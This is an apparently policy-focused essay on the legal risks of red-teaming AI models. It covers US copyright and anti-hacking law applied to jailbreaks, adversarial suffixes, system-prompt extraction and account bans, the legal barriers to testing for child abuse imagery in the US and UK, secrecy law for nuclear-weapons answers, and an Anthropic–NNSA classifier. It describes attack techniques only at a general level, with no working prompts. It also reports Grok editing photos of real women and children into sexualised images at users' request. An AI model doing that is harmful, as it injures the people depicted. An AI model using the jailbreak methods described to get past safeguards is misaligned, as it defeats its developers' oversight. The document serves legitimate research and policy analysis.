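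The Register considered three safeguards: filters, hidden instructions to the model, and safety training. A practically unlimited variety of ordinary prompts can get past them, so none works like a lock that opens only to the right key. She also found no sign that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. She applied the same reasoning to adversarial suffixes, strings of seemingly random text that make a model comply, though she called these the closest example to traditional circumvention. Fine-tuning, in which a user trains a model further on new data, can accidentally weaken its safety training, which made it hard to regard that training as an effective control.

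The evidence of deterrence did not persuade her either. Deng and colleagues had not claimed that section 1201 stopped them from getting around Baidu's controls, and they had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Southen had opened two more accounts and finished his project, although Midjourney banned those as well. The supporters had not identified any study abandoned because of section 1201.

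This standard is hard to meet, because abandoned studies leave few traces and researchers may not want to disclose that they considered breaking a law. Still, with over 350 people behind the letter, the supporters might have found one who could describe a cancelled project, anonymously if necessary. Without such an example, the record shows that researchers feared legal trouble in general but gives little reason to blame section 1201 in particular.

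NTIA gave more weight to researchers' statements about the chilling effect. It also argued that section 1201 still mattered where a contract existed, because breaching a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating the statute. It agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Developers often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract this text would be circumvention. The Register replied that jailbreaking, as described in the record, was unlikely to qualify. NTIA's example is harder than the usual jailbreak, though, because the safeguard protects a specific text that someone may own. A jailbreak used to get bomb-making instructions produces a new answer and doesn't obviously give access to any existing work.

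As a fallback, NTIA had also suggested that the Register could read the existing security exemption to cover at least some trustworthiness research, on the theory that a biased output is a flaw in a system's "security or safety". She declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's authorisation, which would still exclude most of the researchers concerned.

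Another argument against granting the petition was that an exemption for conduct that is already legal might suggest that the same conduct is illegal for anyone the exemption doesn't cover. For example, it could make a hobbyist who jailbreaks a model out of curiosity look more like a lawbreaker.

### A partial win for testers

The petition failed, but its supporters got much of the clarification they had requested. The Copyright Office indicated that using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around rate limits do not by themselves violate section 1201. Researchers who receive legal threats over these techniques can now cite the Office in reply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy told red-teamers they had cause to celebrate, in an analysis co-written by Harley Geiger, who had represented the Hacking Policy Council before the Office.

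The Register's view that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply protects researchers less than an exemption would, because a court could disagree. The Register based that view on a record she repeatedly called thin, and she considered only generative AI services that run on a company's servers.

The Center warns that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption or digital rights management for AI research that has a purpose other than security. This mainly affects white-box testing. Suppose a researcher owns a phone that comes with an encrypted AI model for ranking job applicants, and she decrypts the model to inspect its weights. The security exemption probably covers her if she wants to know whether an attacker could tamper with the rankings, but it might not if she wants to know whether the model ranks women lower, even though she does the same thing to the phone.

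Breaking into a login system also remains risky, as does extracting a system prompt if a court prefers NTIA's view.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Testers would still have been exposed to the CFAA if the petition had succeeded, as its supporters stated explicitly in their draft. The CFAA, which dates from 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information. Exceeding authorised access means using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Another provision punishes people who knowingly send code or commands and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system.

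For years, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's rules could amount to exceeding authorised access. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues found that the same attack on an AI system might therefore be punishable in one part of the country and not in another. The attacks they considered included stealing a model by querying it, recovering its training data, and poisoning the data it learns from. They predicted that the Supreme Court would read the statute narrowly in a case then before it, and argued that this would make machine learning more secure in the long run because researchers could test systems with less fear.

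In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had not violated the CFAA when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database in return for money. His department allowed him to use the database only for police work. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering areas of the computer that are off limits, such as particular files, folders or databases, and not by entering permitted areas for a bad reason. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. It was concerned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break workplace computer rules.

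That helps a researcher whose only violation is using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. But in a footnote, the Court left open whether limits on access must be technological or can also be set by a contract or policy.

### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access?

Kumar returned to the subject with Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney in a 2024 workshop paper, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* The paper treats the legal position of people who attack language models as unsettled after *Van Buren*. It is hard to decide what counts as a gate under that decision's "gates-up-or-down" test.

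A researcher with a valid account has permission to send prompts and receive answers. If she persuades the model to write a nerve-agent recipe, she hasn't opened a folder that was off limits to her, and the recipe may not have existed in any file until the model wrote it. She has arguably used permitted access in a forbidden way, as Van Buren did. A prosecutor could answer that the safeguard is a technological gate that the company closed to such requests, and that she knowingly got past it to obtain information she was not entitled to.

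The argument against liability seems stronger for ordinary jailbreaks. A safeguard that refuses a request 999 times and answers it the thousandth time doesn't show very clearly what is forbidden, and the user can't know beforehand whether a prompt will be refused. The Register's findings lend some support to this argument, although they concern a differently worded statute and do not settle what "authorization" means in the CFAA. The risk of liability is higher when a tester reaches something that already exists and belongs to someone else.

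| What the tester does | Why it may be lawful | Why it may violate the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a model through a valid account to get harmful text | She may use the prompt box, and no closed file or database opens | A court could treat the safeguard as a gate |
| Extracts a hidden system prompt | The model returns it through the normal interface | The text is specific stored information that the company tried to withhold |
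| Tricks an assistant into revealing another user's emails | She can use an account and data of her own instead, which avoids the problem | Another user's mailbox closely resembles the off-limits areas in *Van Buren* |
| Opens a new account after a ban | The service is open to the public and the new login works | The company has withdrawn its permission |
| Sends so many requests that the service fails | She did not intend any damage | Intentionally making a system unavailable is damage, even with a valid account |

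The two statutes can treat new accounts very differently. A valid login is a good defence to a claim of circumvention under section 1201, but liability under the CFAA depends on whether the owner still allows the person in. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company acted without authorisation when it continued to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook users had consented to the access. The court also held that breaching the terms of use isn't enough by itself. An automated suspension notice falls somewhere between terms of use and a cease-and-desist letter, so a banned researcher who opens a second account runs a real risk of CFAA liability, even though the Register found that doing so isn't circumvention.

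### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research almost word for word from the section 1201 exemption. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't count as good faith. Unlike the section 1201 exemption, the policy doesn't require a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission, which makes it more useful to someone testing a remote chatbot.

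A jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak passwords fits this definition well, but a test for racial bias or sexual content fits poorly. In its letter to the Copyright Office, the Justice Department's computer crime section doubted that the security exemption was broad enough to cover research outside "security" concerns. The policy uses nearly the same words as the exemption, so a tester can't safely assume that prosecutors will read the policy more generously. A tester could argue, as NTIA did, that bias is a safety flaw, but the Register declined to adopt that argument.

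Another part of the policy gives some protection to testers who look for bias. Prosecutors are not to charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking the terms of service of a website or online service that is open to the public. A researcher who uses her own account to ask a chatbot questions that its terms forbid should therefore be fairly safe from federal prosecution, whether or not her work counts as security research. She is less safe if the company has expressly revoked her access in writing.

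The policy does not bind private companies or state prosecutors, who can bring charges under state computer-crime laws. It gives defendants no right they could enforce in court, and a later administration can change it. The CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss sue, though in most cases the loss must reach $5,000 within a year. *Van Buren* helps defendants here too, because the Court linked "loss" to technological harm such as corrupted files. But the statute counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as loss, and an AI company's security team could spend $5,000 on an investigation within days. A company's promise not to sue, such as HackerOne's safe harbour, is therefore worth having even where prosecution is unlikely.

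### Court cases since 2025 and the 2027 exemption cycle

In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's section 1201 claim that OpenAI's software had ignored robots.txt, a file websites use to ask automated programs not to copy them. The judge found that such a request does not effectively control access. The ruling is consistent with the Register's view of rate limits, and it makes it harder to argue that a written instruction is an access control under section 1201. It helps less with classifiers, because they block content.

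A month earlier, Amazon had sued Perplexity under the CFAA over an AI browser that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. Amazon argued that the customers' consent was not enough when Amazon objected. If courts accept this argument, a banned researcher who tests through a colleague's account will be in a weaker position.

After the 2024 decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. The Center also saw the renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as another opportunity to protect them. That act shields organisations that share information for cybersecurity purposes, but it may not cover reports of bias or toxicity. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act. A statute could go further than she could, for instance by protecting good-faith testers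 from civil claims under both the CFAA and section 1201.

Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition and will go through the full process again. The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. A renewal can't change the exemption's wording, and the Copyright Office treats any proposal to expand a current exemption as a new petition.

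The Copyright Office has grouped the proposals that need a full hearing into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The 2024 argument for chatbots would probably fail again, because the Register has already found that section 1201 isn't what stops that work. Researchers who need to decrypt a model on a device they own would have a better argument, because they could identify the access control and the program it protects, and no company could end their research by closing an account.

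## Testing for child sexual abuse material in the United Kingdom and the United States

A developer can't authorise anyone to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to test its own model. Its permission to attack the model removes most of a tester's risk under its terms of service and anti-hacking law, but a tester who asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a child may commit a serious crime if the safeguards fail. The developer's own staff run the same risk as outsiders, because the main offences depend on what a person knowingly makes or holds, whatever the reason.

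The law treats a CSAM image itself as the harm, so a tester who sends one to a colleague can commit a further offence. Testers can usually keep most other dangerous outputs, such as a nerve-agent recipe, long enough to show them to the developer.

### Federal offences in the United States

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, studies how US law applies to AI-generated CSAM. In *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (2025), Pfefferkorn points out that using a computer to create CSAM of real children has been a federal crime for almost three decades.

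Section 2252A of the federal criminal code covers receiving, distributing and possessing CSAM. It applies to photographs of real abuse, pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears in a sexual scene, and computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from a real child. Receiving such an image carries at least five years in prison. Section 1466A covers obscene images even if the child depicted doesn't exist, and producing one carries the same five-year minimum.

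Both sections also punish attempts, so a prosecutor could argue that a test was criminal even though the model refused. The tester might answer that she hoped for a refusal and never intended to obtain the image, but few company lawyers would want their client to be the first to make that argument in court.

The Constitution protects some of this material. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child and were not obscene. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that some AI-generated CSAM is protected speech but that some, including fake pornographic images of teenage girls, is not. Section 2252A also contains a defence for certain images made without any actual minor. But a tester can't know beforehand which kind of image a prompt will return. She also may not know whether the model was trained on photographs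 of real children. If it was, that could weaken a claim that no actual minor was used.

Another defence protects people who come across such images and possess fewer than three of them. They must promptly and in good faith either destroy the images or report them to law enforcement, and let nobody else see them.

The defence is little use to a red-teamer because it doesn't cover producing or receiving an image. A tester who makes 3,000 attempts to find a flaw that appears in 0.1% of them would get three images on average, and has about a 58% chance of getting at least three. She also couldn't show them to the engineer who has to fix the model.

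Online service providers must also report apparent CSAM, once they know about it, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the national CyberTipline. They must preserve the reported material for a year. Federal law protects them from liability for reporting and preserving it, but not for making it. If a test gets a model to generate CSAM, the developer may therefore have to report material that its own employee produced.

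The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group, confirms that the reporting duty applies to illegal content from red-teaming. The group's standard template for such reports explains that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This should save investigators from searching for a child who doesn't exist. They have little time to spare, since the reporting system was receiving over 30 million reports a year by 2024. Platforms also label AI-generated files inconsistently, according to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*.

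### Why prosecutors' discretion is not enough

A prosecutor would have little to gain from charging a safety engineer over a documented test. The Justice Department could state publicly in a "comfort letter" that it would not bring such charges, much as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports Pfefferkorn's warning that the government could withdraw such a policy at any time. An executive order would have the same weakness. President Trump, for example, revoked his predecessor's orders on AI within days of taking office.

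Federal law also sets no time limit for prosecuting offences under section 2252A, so a test that one administration tolerated could lead to charges under a later one. A company could seek a private agreement with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for the whole industry.

None of these federal assurances would bind state prosecutors. By August 2025, 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a proposal to override state AI laws but exempted child safety. Pfefferkorn notes that most state CSAM laws target the person who creates or shares an image, not the company that supplied the tool. This somewhat reduces the developer's risk as a business, but red-teamers could still be liable for the images they create.

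The evidence of deterrence is stronger here than in the copyright proceeding. David Rust-Smith is an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. He told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it could, but holds back because it can't tell which parts are legally risky. If one of its models performs badly, the team has to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM.

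Pfefferkorn had also studied the problem through interviews. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* draws on conversations with 52 people, including platform staff, police, legislators and victims, and finds that legal risk hinders red-teaming for CSAM. AI companies have an interest in telling researchers that they need more legal protection. Thorn has less of an interest in saying so, but its account also suggests that legal risk hinders testing. The law doesn't stop all testing, though. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but didn't describe their methods.

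### Pfefferkorn's safe harbour and the Grok controversy

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, tightly written law that lets AI companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. To keep offenders from claiming its protection, she suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. She would pattern the law on the REPORT Act of 2024, which extended the time companies must preserve reports and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

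The proposal got much wider attention in January 2026. On Christmas Eve, Elon Musk had announced that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, could now edit images and video. Pfefferkorn (2026) writes in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, a New York Times article, that numerous users of X, Musk's social network, then asked Grok to edit photographs of real women and even children to show them in bikinis or less, and that Grok often complied.

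Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Union opened formal proceedings against X, and the British regulator Ofcom began an investigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Musk claimed that Grok had made "literally zero" naked images of children, and later put restrictions on X and Grok.

Pfefferkorn argued that companies should rigorously test how people can manipulate their models, and that current law deters this testing. She called on Congress to hold immediate hearings and create a safe harbour.

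Grok is a weaker example of the problem than it first appears. xAI could have lawfully discovered that the editing feature undressed people by testing it on photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, which would have revealed much of what went wrong. Lawful tests could not have shown as reliably whether any additional safeguards for children worked. A safe harbour only helps a company that wants to test, and *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a Pixel Envy blog post that agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law, doubts that xAI was much interested in making an "unfiltered" product safer.

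Some outside researchers would avoid certain tests even if the law allowed them. AI Forensics, a research group that examined Grok, did not check whether X's edit button could still produce harmful images. Its spokesperson said doing so would be unethical, according to Briefly's *Musk claims Grok made "literally zero" naked child sex images*.

### Bills in Congress and the states

Arkansas criminal law already protects AI safety testing. Act 977, which the governor signed in April 2025, bans possession of computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real children in sexual situations. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*, the act also defines "adversarial testing", which includes red-teaming, and exempts good-faith AI safety evaluations. A tester in Arkansas could still face charges under federal law, which is stricter.

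In April 2026, OpenAI recommended that states protect good-faith safety research and red-teaming, but not negligent or reckless conduct. It also asked for clear federal protection for "image-based red teaming", in cooperation with the Justice Department. The same document urges states to make clear that attempting to produce CSAM is a crime, even when safeguards block the prompt. A state that adopted this recommendation without the protection for red-teaming would increase the legal risk to red-teamers.

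Congress has shown more interest in imposing duties on AI companies than in giving them legal protection for testing. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which would require chatbot providers to assess risks to children, including sexual exploitation, before offering a chatbot to minors, every year after that, and before any major update. Its risk-assessment provisions include no immunity for staff who might produce illegal images during an assessment.

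Congress is considering immunity in a related case. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) summarises a bill that would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement under contract and meet specific security requirements. The bill passed one chamber in May 2026. It doesn't protect AI testing, but it resembles Pfefferkorn's proposal in giving immunity to a small group of identifiable organisations for a defined job.

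### The British testing defence

British law treats realistic AI-generated images of child abuse much like photographs. In England and Wales, making one can lead to ten years in prison. A person with a legitimate reason for possessing an image has a defence, but there is no equally general defence for making one. Hanson (2025), in *Crime and Policing Bill*, said in the House of Lords that ministers had concluded companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk.

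In November 2025 the UK government announced a solution alongside new figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and has it removed. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says that reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in January to October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a webpage on which the IWF confirmed at least one illegal image or video, and a page may contain many.

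The number of individual AI images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, while the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counted 8,029 AI images and videos that showed realistic abuse in all of 2025. These figures are good evidence that offenders use AI to make such material, but they don't show which models the offenders used or how much of it better testing would have prevented.

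The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating defences for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. The government announced that the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary would designate testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF. Officials could also receive authorisation. Testers may check whether someone built or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary product can be used to create it.

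An earlier version of the bill would have allowed only tests for child abuse images. The government widened it to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming. Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. The table gives the offences for England and Wales; Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists.

| What the test might produce or involve | Offences on the list |
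|---|---|
| Photographs of children, or realistic imitations | Making, distributing or possessing indecent images |
| Other images of children, such as drawings | Possessing prohibited images |
| Tools for creating abuse images | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator |
| Guidance for offenders | Possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Intimate images of adults | Creating them, requesting their creation or sharing them |
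| Extreme pornography | Possessing it, or possessing or publishing images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Other indecent material | Publishing obscene articles or sending indecent messages |

The list leaves out two offences that the same Act creates. One covers pornography that depicts sex between relatives, and the other covers pornography in which an adult pretends to be under 16. The Secretary of State can add both offences to the list by regulations.

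Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give the Secretary of State the power to create a defence for testers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. A developer that relied on the Act alone to run a direct test would have no more protection than before. The new offence of making or possessing an image generator was not yet in force by late August. It will carry up to five years in prison, and it could affect white-box testers who retrain a model to find out how easily offenders could adapt it.

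The Act leaves most of the conditions to ministers, and Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations. Ministers can impose conditions on an authorisation, change them, charge fees to recover costs, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also make it an offence to break a condition, punishable by a fine at most. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office defends this flexibility, arguing that AI changes quickly and ministers may need to authorise new testers without delay.

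Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, promised "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. The government also said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design protection against leaks and support for testers. The plans are sensible, but a company deciding whether to apply will want to know how long it may keep an image, who may see it and whether the test can run on its usual servers. Where the test runs is particularly important for American developers because a British authorisation gives no defence under US law. A company that runs the model in the United States, or sends the results there, could still commit a federal offence.

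### Testing without producing illegal images

Companies that don't want to risk a direct test look for lawful substitutes, such as checking whether a model refuses a category of request, testing its safeguards on material that is legal to possess, or examining related abilities separately. The Technology Coalition recommends involving child-safety specialists and lawyers in deciding which risks a company can test directly and which need a substitute. US law on CSAM concerns visual depictions, so tests of written answers are legally safer, although obscenity law can apply to text.

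Thorn reasons from what a model can do with lawful subjects. If a model can depict both children and adult nudity, Thorn assumes that it can combine the two. This gives developers a reason to add safeguards, or to remove one of the subjects from the training data, without anyone having to produce an illegal image.

The inference is less reliable when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results to Mithani from a harmless version of the problem. Her team used automated filtering to remove about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children, but the model could still combine concepts in an image, such as a child wearing glasses. So a developer can't assume that filtering out most of the examples removes the ability.

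Substitutes also can't measure how often the complete system fails. Suppose a model can produce CSAM and a classifier is supposed to block every such image. Tests on lawful subjects can confirm that the model has this ability, but they don't measure the classifier's error rate on illegal images. Without direct attempts, a developer can't use the 3/n rule to put an upper limit on that rate, however many lawful prompts it has tried. The developer can ask an authorised body to check a classifier against real material, but this is slow, as Thorn's experience shows.

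The result of a substitute test can also mislead outsiders. The Technology Coalition notes that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very different result from 500 in 10 million, and that a company may report more failures because it has become better at finding them. It wants companies to explain what they tested and what they could not test. If the law kept a red team from prompting a model for CSAM, the fact that the model produced none during red-teaming is little evidence that it cannot do so.

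### Offenders, testers and the children depicted

Some critics fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to get legal protection. Protecting testers based on their conduct, as Longpre and colleagues proposed, is not enough for CSAM, because an impostor gets what he wants as soon as the model produces the image. Deciding in advance who may test makes more sense here, and both the British scheme and Pfefferkorn's proposal take this approach.

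They would not exclude every offender. Someone could seek a job at an AI company for this purpose, or set up his own company. Britain's requirement of ministerial approval protects better against sham companies than an employment contract. A US law could add a similar safeguard, for instance by requiring companies to register their testers, log every test and keep the images on a system from which staff can't copy them.

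Limits on who may test can also block useful research. An independent researcher with a good idea would normally need a contract with a company or a minister's approval, which might be hard to get for a study that could embarrass the company or the government. This drawback seems acceptable for CSAM, provided that groups such as the IWF and Thorn, which know how offenders behave, can take part.

Software can reduce the harm to testers by classifying many outputs so that fewer people have to look at them, but someone must still check whether the software is right. Pixel Envy complains that AI companies often outsource red-teaming to contractors in developing countries. Pfefferkorn's safe harbour would cover contractors, so without conditions on working hours and psychological support, a company could use it to pass the worst work to people with little power to refuse.

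A more basic objection is that testing for abuse images creates more of them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) disputes the idea that synthetic images have no victims. Offenders have used AI to make sexual images of children who had never been abused, to make new images of known survivors, and to help them groom and extort children. A survivor may reasonably object to any new image of herself, even if only one engineer sees it before deleting it.

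Regulators could reduce this harm by barring testers from using photographs or names of real children, requiring them to stop once they have enough evidence, and setting strict rules for deletion. A model trained on abuse images could still reproduce a real victim's likeness without anyone asking for it. The strongest argument for direct testing is that offenders will run the same tests after release, without limits and intending to keep the results. A small number of images in a secure system is a lesser harm than a flaw that lets thousands of users make them. This justifies direct testing only where testers can't get the answer from lawful substitutes and the developer will act on the result.

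### Should testing be compulsory?

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the proposed testing power in November 2025 but argued that developers should have a duty to use it. 5Rights Foundation's *Grok AI fails child safety* calls more broadly for regulators to enforce responsible design on companies that rush products to market. The argument for making testing compulsory is that a voluntary scheme attracts companies that were already careful. If Pixel Envy is right about xAI, a legal defence for testing would not have changed Grok.

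A government can't sensibly require a test while running it remains a crime, so the defence has to come first. Even then, a duty to test would miss part of the problem. Mithani reports that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included photographs of real abuse. A developer could test such a model before publishing the weights, but that test would not cover versions that offenders later retrained. Britain's new offence of making or adapting an image generator is aimed at those offenders.

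Companies might also run the minimum number of easy tests and report a perfect score. A regulator could make this harder by having an authorised outside body choose some of the tests. Small developers might need to share such a body, since few could afford their own secure system and specialist staff. Cost is a much weaker excuse for large companies that offer image generation to the public, and requiring them to test seems justified once they can do it legally.

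## Testing for nuclear and biological weapons knowledge under secrecy law

Answers about nuclear weapons are much harder to judge than abuse images, which anyone can recognize as a failure of an image generator's safeguards. A model can write several confident-sounding pages that would be useless to a bomb-maker, and most testers couldn't tell them from a working design. Most of the people who can tell the difference work for governments, and US secrecy law limits what they may tell anyone else.

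### Restricted Data

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs under strict secrecy. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, explains that Congress continued these controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and called the protected information "Restricted Data". The Code of Federal Regulations defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

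Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data is different because its definition includes "all data" that the government hasn't released, so the information is secret from the moment it is created, even if a student works it out alone from library books. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson apply it to language models in *AI “Born Secret”?*. They see a high chance of liability if a model gives instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if it assembled them from public sources.

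The main precedent is a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had collected his material from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before, and a judge temporarily stopped publication. The government later dropped the case, so no court gave a final ruling on the government's argument.

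The Act punishes people who communicate or receive Restricted Data only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. That should protect most safety testers. But Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed the magazine had reason to believe this once the government had shown that the article could do harm. They add that a developer's own warnings about nuclear risk could count against it. That would perversely reward companies for keeping quiet about the risk. The *Progressive* ruling is also a weak basis for prosecuting a company that tests in private, because it was a preliminary order against a magazine that wanted to publish.

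### What happens when a company questions its own model

Suppose a company asks its model 3,000 questions about nuclear weapons and saves the answers. Most will probably be wrong or available in a library. If a few are correct and still secret, they may have been Restricted Data from the moment the model wrote them. The company can safely keep the wrong answers, but it can't tell them apart from the secret ones, which it may not be allowed to keep.

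Finding out whether a chatbot's answers contain Restricted Data is difficult. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may decide whether information that people in the United States generated privately, without a government contract, is Restricted Data. They must decide in writing and can't delegate the decision. This process could work for a magazine article, but it is unlikely to work for 3,000 chatbot answers.

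The company might instead ask a weapons scientist for an informal opinion. But people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in open publications, because doing so would reveal that the information is correct. If the scientist receives an unpublished transcript that may contain Restricted Data, she has to submit it for official review. Posting the transcript online wouldn't solve the problem, because unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify information.

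A company that tests to prevent harm and keeps its records secure has a good defence against criminal charges. Its legal risk grows if it sends transcripts to contractors or publishes examples in a paper. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Act. Independent researchers face the same rules, usually without lawyers or government contacts. For companies and researchers alike, it is easiest to ask only textbook questions, but those are the least likely to reveal a serious flaw.

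Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer publishes a model's weights and the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. With a closed model, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret, because the developer can filter them. Developers who publish weights can't recall them, so they have the strongest reason to test before release.

### Anthropic's tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration

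Anthropic avoided much of this difficulty by taking its model to people who already had the secrets. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they started with Claude 3 Sonnet and then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in one before.

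Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that after a year of these tests, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's account contains no results from the red-teaming, so readers can't tell whether any version of Claude gave NNSA a dangerous answer.

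Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier that labels nuclear conversations as concerning or benign. They couldn't share real conversations without exposing users' data, and NNSA couldn't share its secret material, so they took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more like them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

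The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the approximate make-up of the test set. If s is the share of concerning prompts, then

0.948s + (1 − s) = 0.962,

which gives s of about 0.73. Out of 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier missed about 11.

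Anthropic concluded that the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but 80 benign prompts are too few to support that. By the 3/n rule, zero errors on 80 prompts is consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. The true upper bound is probably higher, because prompts generated from the same examples resemble one another. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it calculated the final score on new prompts or on ones it had already used to improve the classifier.

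Even a low false-alarm rate matters when concerning conversations are rare. Suppose there are ten in a million. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,000 innocent conversations. Reviewers would find roughly one real case for every hundred false ones.

Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic before announcing it in August 2025, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Use with real users confirmed that false alarms happen, as the classifier wrongly flagged people discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.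 This was a fair blind test of obvious cases, but it is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a specialist who hides his purpose.

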